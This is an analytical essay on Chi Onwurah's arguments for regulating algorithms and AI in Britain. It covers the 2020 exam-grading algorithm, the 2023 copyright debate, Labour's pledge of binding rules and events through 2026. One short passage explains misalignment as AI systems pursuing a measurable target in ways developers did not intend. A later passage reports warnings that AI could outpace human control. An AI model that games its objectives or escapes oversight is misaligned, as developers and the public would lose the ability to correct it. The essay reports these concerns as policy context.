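Onwurah questioned Williamson in the Commons on 7 September. Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2020) records the exchange. Johnson had blamed a "mutant algorithm", and she accused Williamson of treating the algorithm's decisions like an "educational horoscope". She asked him to accept that algorithms are "neither biology nor astrology" but tools that do what they are told, and that they cannot predict an individual's performance. She also asked him to accept that they need a "robust regulatory framework" before anyone uses them in the public or private sector.

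Williamson said he very much agreed about the framework and that algorithms help to manage grade boundaries every year and always will. He did not say who would regulate them or under what law, and he did not respond to Onwurah's other two points.

This algorithm plainly did what it was told to do. Ministers chose to hold results close to those of earlier years, and Ofqual chose to give a school's past results more weight than its teachers' grades and to exempt small classes. Ofqual also knew that the model would grade some strong pupils at weak schools too low. An MP on the committee estimated that these pupils made up about 0.2% of young people, and Taylor replied that the problem had taken up much of Ofqual's time. Lawyers had advised that extra rules to correct such cases would be arbitrary, so Ofqual left the cases to appeals. A former head of Ofqual later blamed "human decision-making"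 rather than the algorithm, according to a June 2021 headline in EdCentral's *News tagged Algorithm*.

It is harder to say whose decisions were to blame. FE News' *Mutant Algorithm Exam Fiasco* reported that Green held Williamson responsible. Taylor's evidence partly supports her, because Ofqual had first advised holding exams with social distancing, and Williamson cancelled them without consulting Ofqual further. But Taylor confirmed that Ofqual decided how the algorithm was designed, and said that the "fundamental mistake" was to believe the public would ever accept it.

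Onwurah's claim about individuals needs qualifying. An algorithm can estimate a person's chances, which may be useful, but it cannot turn a probability into the result of an exam that nobody sat. Taylor gave MPs the example of 1,000 students who each have an 80% chance of an A. In a normal year about 200 of them would miss it, so a model that keeps to the usual standard must give 200 of them a B. If nothing distinguishes the students, about 160 of those 200 would have got an A in the exam, and about 160 of the 800 who were given an A would have missed it. The national total is right, but 320 students have the wrong grade. Teachers' rankings should reduce that number, though nobody can say by how much.

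Teachers could not predict individuals' grades reliably either, and the grades they gave were too high overall. This argument therefore applies to calculated grades of any kind, and does not show that the teachers' grades were more accurate. Taylor accepted much of the argument, telling MPs that statistical prediction was "simply not accurate enough" and that the process felt unfair because students could do nothing to affect their results.

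### Would regulation have prevented it?

Ofqual, the regulator that built the model, had legal duties to keep grades valid, maintain standards and command public confidence. It tested about a dozen approaches, checked for effects on different groups and consulted ten outside advisers. In a normal year Ofqual supervises the exam boards that award the grades, but in 2020, as Taylor explained, it was building the system together with the boards and the education department. No separate body had the job of approving the model before use, so Onwurah's demand for a framework makes most sense as a demand for independent checking.

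Secrecy made such checking harder. Ofqual published an outline of its method in advance but withheld the details until results day. Its *Letter to heads of centre summer 2020 results* (2020) explained that some schools could otherwise have worked out their results early. That was a good reason not to tell schools, but outside experts could have examined the model in confidence, much as Onwurah in 2016 had wanted regulators to examine companies' algorithms. The Royal Statistical Society had offered help, but the committee's chair, Robert Halfon, said the society had found Ofqual's conditions too strict. Ofqual replied that one of its advisers sat on the society's education policy group.

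An independent reviewer would probably have noticed the advantage for small classes and asked for a better appeals process, but might not have stopped the model, which had passed Ofqual's own tests for bias. Jones and Safak (2020), in *Can algorithms ever make the grade?*, thought that a standardisation algorithm could have worked in principle, and called for a more transparent, accountable and inclusive process. The Committee on Standards in Public Life's *Decision-making by algorithm must meet Nolan’s tests* (2020) called the affair a "high stakes example" of problems it had anticipated in a report that February. The Office for Statistics Regulation began a review of how the models were built and overseen, and warned in *The exams algorithm story is about more than just exams* that the backlash could damage confidence in statistical models generally.

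Williamson's comparison with ordinary years was accurate but left out the main difference, which was that there were no exam papers to mark in 2020. In ordinary years, statistical predictions guide grade boundaries, but examiners can also look at pupils' work before they settle a boundary, and each pupil's own marks decide which side of it they fall on.

### The rules that followed

A written question of 1 September 2020 asked the Cabinet Office who was responsible for monitoring algorithms in public services. In its answer, published by Parallel Parliament, the Cabinet Office cited guidance on ethics and AI and promised more transparency, but did not name a responsible person or body.

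In November the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation published its bias review, which called for mandatory transparency in the public sector. The Centre acknowledged public nervousness about algorithms, "exacerbated by the events of this summer" (quoted in Trendall, 2021, *Was 2020 a watershed for public sector use of algorithms?*). It also recommended that each sector have clear standards for auditing algorithms and monitoring bias, which is closer to what the A-level model had lacked.

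Ministers acted on transparency first. The CDEI worked with the Cabinet Office's digital staff and members of the public on what public bodies should disclose. Its polling in July 2020 had found that 38% of people did not know that organisations used algorithms to support decisions using personal data, according to its report *Engaging with the public about algorithmic transparency in the public sector* (2021). The Cabinet Office published a disclosure standard on 29 November 2021, the day Onwurah gave up the digital brief. Hansard's *Standard for Algorithmic Transparency* (2021) records the government's claim that Britain was among the first countries to develop one. But the government did not require all departments to use the standard until February 2024.

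The standard would have done little to help the pupils of 2020. Ofqual published a technical report of more than 300 pages, far more than most public bodies are likely to disclose about an algorithm, but only on results day. To help those pupils, disclosure would have had to come earlier, and someone would have needed the power to act on it.

The Data (Use and Access) Act, which Parliament passed in June 2025 under Labour, loosened the law on automated decisions by letting organisations fully automate a wider range of significant decisions. They must tell the person affected and allow them to contest the decision or ask for human intervention, and stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. Even the older, stricter rule arguably did not cover the A-level model, because teachers' rankings went into every calculation and the decisions were therefore not fully automated.

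In a September 2024 debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Technology in Public Services* (2024), Onwurah named unfair exam algorithms alongside the Post Office software failures that sent innocent people to prison, and said that such stories entrench opposition to technology. In her May 2025 speech on the Data (Use and Access) Bill, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025), she spoke as chair of the science committee and described herself as a "tech evangelist".

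## Her case against light-touch AI regulation, 2023 to 2024

Eight weeks before the white paper came out, Onwurah spoke for Labour in a Commons debate on AI developers' use of other people's creative work, a subject the white paper left aside.

### The copyright debate of February 2023

Developers train generative AI models, which produce text, images or music, by copying huge numbers of existing works for software to find patterns in. Under UK copyright law they generally need a licence to do this, although researchers may copy works for non-commercial analysis. In June 2022 the Intellectual Property Office (IPO), the government agency for copyright, proposed a much wider text and data mining exception. It would have let anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for computer analysis without a licence, even for profit. Copyright owners could still have charged for access but could not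 have opted out.

Onwurah's main objection, in the debate of 1 February 2023 recorded by Parallel Parliament, was that creators would lose licence income. She also objected that foreign companies could "scrape" British work for profit without paying. She cited government figures that the creative industries employed over 3.2 million people and contributed £115 billion to the economy before the pandemic, and asked whether the IPO had estimated what the exception would add to that economy or cost it. The question was reasonable, since the policy's whole purpose was economic. But her figures don't show the exception's likely effect, because the official definition of the creative industries includes software firms, some of which stood to gain. Creators would also lose only the income from licences that developers would otherwise have bought in Britain, and she did not estimate that amount.

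She also called the proposal a charter for the "automation and industrialisation" of impersonation, and mentioned that the singer Rick Astley was suing another musician for imitating him. The example fits badly because the exception was about copying works to analyse them, and would not have made an unlawful imitation lawful.

Onwurah then turned from copyright to future risks, saying Britain should prepare for dangers such as the potential for opaque AI systems to "diverge from our intended objectives". AI researchers call this misalignment. It can happen when a developer trains a system to score well on a measurable target and the system does so in a way the developer did not want. People may not notice the problem in time if they cannot see how the system works. The dating algorithm she had described earlier, by contrast, did exactly what its owner wanted. She did not develop the point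 about misalignment, but it is an early sign of the concern with powerful models that Labour took up later that year.

George Freeman, the science minister, replied that the EU, the US, Japan and Singapore all had wider exemptions than Britain, though "structured differently". The EU lets copyright owners opt out of commercial mining. The US has no specific exemption and relies on fair use, a general doctrine that courts apply case by case. The comparison therefore supports loosening British law somewhat, but it does not clearly support an exception without an opt-out.

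Freeman also wanted rules that would not "drive AI creators and investors out". Onwurah intervened to say that the US and the EU had already made progress in regulating AI and that Britain was behind them. She was right about the EU, which had published a draft law in 2021. The US had produced little at federal level beyond voluntary guidance.

By then the proposal was unlikely to go ahead. Freeman told MPs that the two ministers responsible accepted it had not received the support they expected, but he could not confirm a change of policy until other ministers agreed. The government later dropped the proposal.

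Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, describes a court case that suggests a limit to what creators gained from this. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which develops an image generator, for copying its photographs, but dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. A licence requirement does little for a British photographer if the developer copies the photographs abroad. Freeman was therefore right that developers could go elsewhere, though his exception would not have got the photographer paid either.

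### The speech of June 2023

On 14 June 2023 Chloe Smith, standing in for Donelan as science secretary, defended the white paper in the Commons. She told MPs that British business had welcomed its "flexible framework" (Parallel Parliament). That evening Onwurah spoke at an event held by OpenUK, which promotes open-source technology. She said that the government's digital agenda, "from the data bill, to the AI strategy", either lacked ambition or was "wholly inadequate". *Chi Onwurah's Speech at OpenUK's Honours Event June 2023* (Brock, 2023) gives the full text.

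She did not mention the white paper, which was then eleven weeks old. She also did not mention it in the contributions to debates with the science department that Parallel Parliament lists for her between its publication and the 2024 election. Those deal with European research funding, animal testing, space and internet-connected devices. She may have raised it in a written question, but no direct criticism stands out in the record, so her view has to be inferred from what she said about regulation in general.

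A Labour colleague was more direct in a debate on 29 June, also recorded by Parallel Parliament, saying ministers had "failed even to cover the basics in their AI White Paper" and were putting off decisions with consultations that would take up to two years.

Onwurah argued on economic grounds that the Conservatives were wrong to believe regulation is bad for growth. She described a "virtuous cycle" in which good regulation leads more people to trust and use digital technology, this encourages investment, and investment spreads the technology to more sectors. She used the government's own label, "pro-innovation regulatory regime", for Labour's plans.

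Onwurah said there was "strong evidence" that a lack of agile regulation was undermining competition and productivity, but she cited no study. She also said that Britain had the lowest business investment in the G7 "as a result". Britain's low investment goes back decades and has many possible causes, so it is weak evidence about the effects of AI rules.

Ministers shared her concern about public trust in AI. On the day of the white paper, a minister told MPs that one of AI's biggest risks was that people would become "too scared to adopt it", according to a UK Parliament transcript. They disagreed with her about whether winning people's trust required new law or only guidance from existing regulators.

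Opinion polls give some support to Onwurah's case. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, the campaigner oliritchie cites a December 2025 poll in which 89% of the British public wanted an independent AI regulator, and a 2026 poll in which 85% wanted stronger laws. Independent regulators had a net favourability of +26, compared with −24 for AI companies. It seems plausible that people would trust an AI product more if a regulator had checked it, but these polls only record what people say they want and do not show that a law has ever made people use AI more.

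Trust may also be unnecessary for adoption. Onwurah noted how popular ChatGPT had become "in recent months", and people had taken it up under the rules she was criticising. In the 2026 poll, 79% of those most hopeful about AI also wanted stronger laws, so people can be enthusiastic about the technology and still want it regulated.

In September 2024 Onwurah put the claim more strongly, telling MPs that "only public confidence in AI" would drive its adoption in public services, this time citing work by the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. But the Home Office had adopted its visa algorithm without seeking public confidence. Distrust probably matters more later, when it can force a public body to give up a system it has already paid for, as happened with the exam algorithm.

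The last step, from use to investment, depends on the kind of rule, because a clear standard can reassure investors but a costly or vague one can put them off. She did not say how to tell which a standard would be.

### A better example: connected devices

Onwurah's case against voluntary regulation was stronger for internet-connected products, such as doorbells, televisions and baby monitors, than for AI. When a Commons committee debated security rules for these products on 11 September 2023, she recalled that hackers had used household devices in 2016 to bring down major websites, including Twitter and Spotify. In December 2016 ministers had told her that cyber-security was a top priority. They then relied on a voluntary code of practice, and by 2020 they had acknowledged that it had failed. Parliament legislated in 2022, and the rules were due to take effect in April 2024.

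Seven years had passed between the attacks and the debate, and people had bought millions of insecure devices in that time. Labour supported the new rules, but Onwurah argued that manufacturers would also have benefited from knowing the requirements earlier. Freeman replied that the pandemic had intervened, that Britain was still ahead of the EU, and that the government had wanted to avoid "heavy-handed legislation on day one".

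The example shows that a voluntary code can fail and that waiting for it to fail has drawbacks. It applies only partly to AI, because experts already agreed on the basic measures for connected devices, such as ending the use of easily guessed default passwords. In 2023 nobody had an equally simple list for large AI models, which was ministers' main reason for waiting.

### Binding rules for a few companies

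On 6 February 2024, the day the government published its response to the white paper consultation, Onwurah opened the State of Open conference in London. POLITICO's *Rishi bides his time on AI* (2024) reported that civil servants from the science department would attend in "listening mode". Thant (2024) reported in *Labour frontbencher advocates for open source software and regulatory innovation* that Onwurah promised a Labour government would "urgently introduce binding regulation" for the few firms that build the most capable models.

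Peter Kyle, the shadow science secretary, had announced the policy in November 2023, and most of what is known about its content comes from him. LBC's *Labour vows to force firms developing powerful AI to meet requirements* (2023) reported that companies would have to tell the government before they trained a model above a certain level of capability, and carry out safety tests under independent oversight. The New Statesman reported that they would also need security measures to limit the unintended spread of dangerous technology. In February 2024 Kyle said that a statutory code would also require companies to share their test data with the government, according to Deniston, Edwards and Bond of the law firm Bird & Bird in *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*.

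| | Government, February 2024 | Onwurah, February 2024 | Kyle, 2023 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies affected | Users and developers of AI in every sector, through existing regulators | A small group building the most powerful models | Those training models above a capability threshold |
| New duties | None in law; voluntary safety commitments from leading developers | Binding rules, without details | Report before training, test for safety, share test data |
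| Enforcement | Existing regulators under existing law; none for voluntary commitments | Not specified | Independent oversight of tests; no enforcer named |

On the most powerful AI models, Labour and the government differed over timing. Labour would have legislated immediately, while ministers by then expected to need binding duties eventually. The Stack, a technology news site, called Labour's approach "a very different tack" from the government's, which was only partly true for these models.

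Onwurah's proposal was narrower than her past criticism. Binding rules for a handful of developers would not have covered the visa tool or the exam algorithm, which were both far less capable than the largest models. Nor would they have applied to a firm that built its own software to shortlist job applicants. The proposal left open who would regulate such systems, a question she had raised for years.

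She said people need a basic level of trust that technology is safe, "just as with food or an electrical product". Food law applies to corner cafés as well as to the largest manufacturers, so the comparison, if it holds, also supports safety duties for everyone who sells AI, with heavier duties for the most dangerous products.

For everyone else, Onwurah proposed a Regulatory Innovation Office, which would remove barriers to new products. She said some technology companies had to deal with several regulators at once. In a debate on the space industry that April, she said the office would set regulators targets for approvals, benchmarked against other countries, and guide them using Labour's industrial strategy. In another debate, she drew on her years at Ofcom to argue that regulation can either open up competition or obstruct it.

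This was a sensible answer to a real complaint, but it fits poorly with her argument about trust. A regulator that must meet a speed target may check less carefully, which would give people less reason to trust what it approves. Much would depend on whether the office also measured the quality of decisions.

### Ministers' case for waiting

Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, said at the AI Safety Summit in November 2023 that binding rules would probably be necessary but that he would not "rush to regulate". Donelan defended this position most fully on 13 December, when she told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that "rushing to legislate will not help anybody" (*Oral evidence*, 2023).

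She argued that no country yet fully understood the risks, so a law might restrict the wrong things and stifle useful products. Legislation takes about a year in Britain, but companies would release their next models within six months, and the voluntary commitments were already in place. She added that the EU's new AI Office would not be fully working for two or three years, while Britain's institute could already test models.

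Greg Clark, the committee's Conservative chair, was not convinced and asked how a one-clause bill requiring regulators to have due regard to the government's own principles could stifle innovation. Donelan did not identify any harm, but said regulators already had to obey the law and that it would be "very peculiar" to legislate on one aspect of AI alone.

Donelan's argument about speed explains why ministers wanted voluntary agreements first, but not why they could not prepare a bill at the same time. By her own estimate, a bill introduced with the white paper in March 2023 could have become law by the spring of 2024. Her argument about ignorance was better, at least for the most powerful models, because it is hard to write a legal safety test when scientists do not agree on what to test for. However, Kyle's proposed duty to report large training runs did not require such agreement, and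 would have given officials some of the information they lacked.

Sarah Munby, the department's most senior civil servant, made probably the best case against new law for ordinary AI systems. She said regulators mostly had the powers they needed because existing law already governs outcomes. Data protection law, for example, already requires fairness, so companies needed guidance on how to comply. Onwurah had said something close to this in 2016. But when MPs asked for an analysis of the gaps in regulators' powers, Donelan said the department had not done one "as formally" as they wanted, and Munby said only that it might at some point be appropriate to share more. Outsiders therefore could not check Munby's claim about those powers.

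### Labour's pledge in government

Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", nearly the same words Onwurah had used in February. In the King's Speech that month, which sets out a government's legislative plans, ministers said they would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" but, as Deniston and colleagues pointed out, did not name an AI bill.

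The government made more progress on the other half of her February speech. Kyle announced the new office to Parliament on 8 October, three months after the election (*Regulatory Innovation Office*, 2024). The government had promised binding rules but not yet introduced them. In *UK statement at WTO AI conference* (2024), a government representative said they would come "soon" and would strengthen public trust and business confidence, as Onwurah had argued.

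In 2025, as chair of the science committee, Onwurah called for the delayed AI safety bill, but she did not mention it in *Defining our optimal role in the global AI ecosystem*, her June article for the New Statesman. In the article, she praised the government's plan to spread AI through the economy and wanted Britain to "go hard and fast" to catch up with competitors. She also wrote that open-source AI could build trust because outsiders can scrutinise it. Openness does help with scrutiny, but a developer can publish a model without testing it properly, and nobody can recall a published model if it proves dangerous.

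Other Labour politicians continued to press the government for AI legislation. In December 2025, LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* blamed "competing priorities" for the lack of a bill, and reported that more than 100 parliamentarians from several parties wanted the government to keep its promise. In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* called for a single AI regulator with enforcement powers. The committee's chair, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, said people should know when organisations use AI in decisions that affect them. His view is closer to Onwurah's criticism of the visa algorithm than the manifesto pledge was.

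Sobel also proposed a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, to support the ban, but the government said it was not the right approach. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in the autumn that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a leading language model in Britain. John Buyers, a lawyer whom Breese quotes, thought this was overstated because a developer that trains on unlicensed work mainly risks a civil lawsuit. Copyright law is also a poor substitute for safety rules, because a developer could license every work it used and still build a dangerous model.

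On 30 November 2026 Burnham told a committee of MPs that the country needed "a new conversation about AI". In the transcript published by committee member Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, he reads from a letter by the AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute). The institute warned that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the institute also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods.

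In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham responded by urging nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems. He wanted a deal in 2027, when Britain chairs the G20 group of major economies, and indicated that such principles should come before a dedicated British bill.

The leading developers are mostly American or Chinese, so a British law could not stop them from training a dangerous model in their own countries. That is a good reason to seek an agreement, but a weaker reason to postpone a bill. Britain could set minimum standards for models sold in its own market, as oliritchie argues, which would give it a working example to show other governments. Donelan's reason for delay is also weaker now, because the institute has had three years to study the models. It still cannot compel a company to submit one for testing. By December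 2026, nearly two and a half years after the election, ministers had not introduced the binding regulation that Onwurah had said Labour would urgently bring in.
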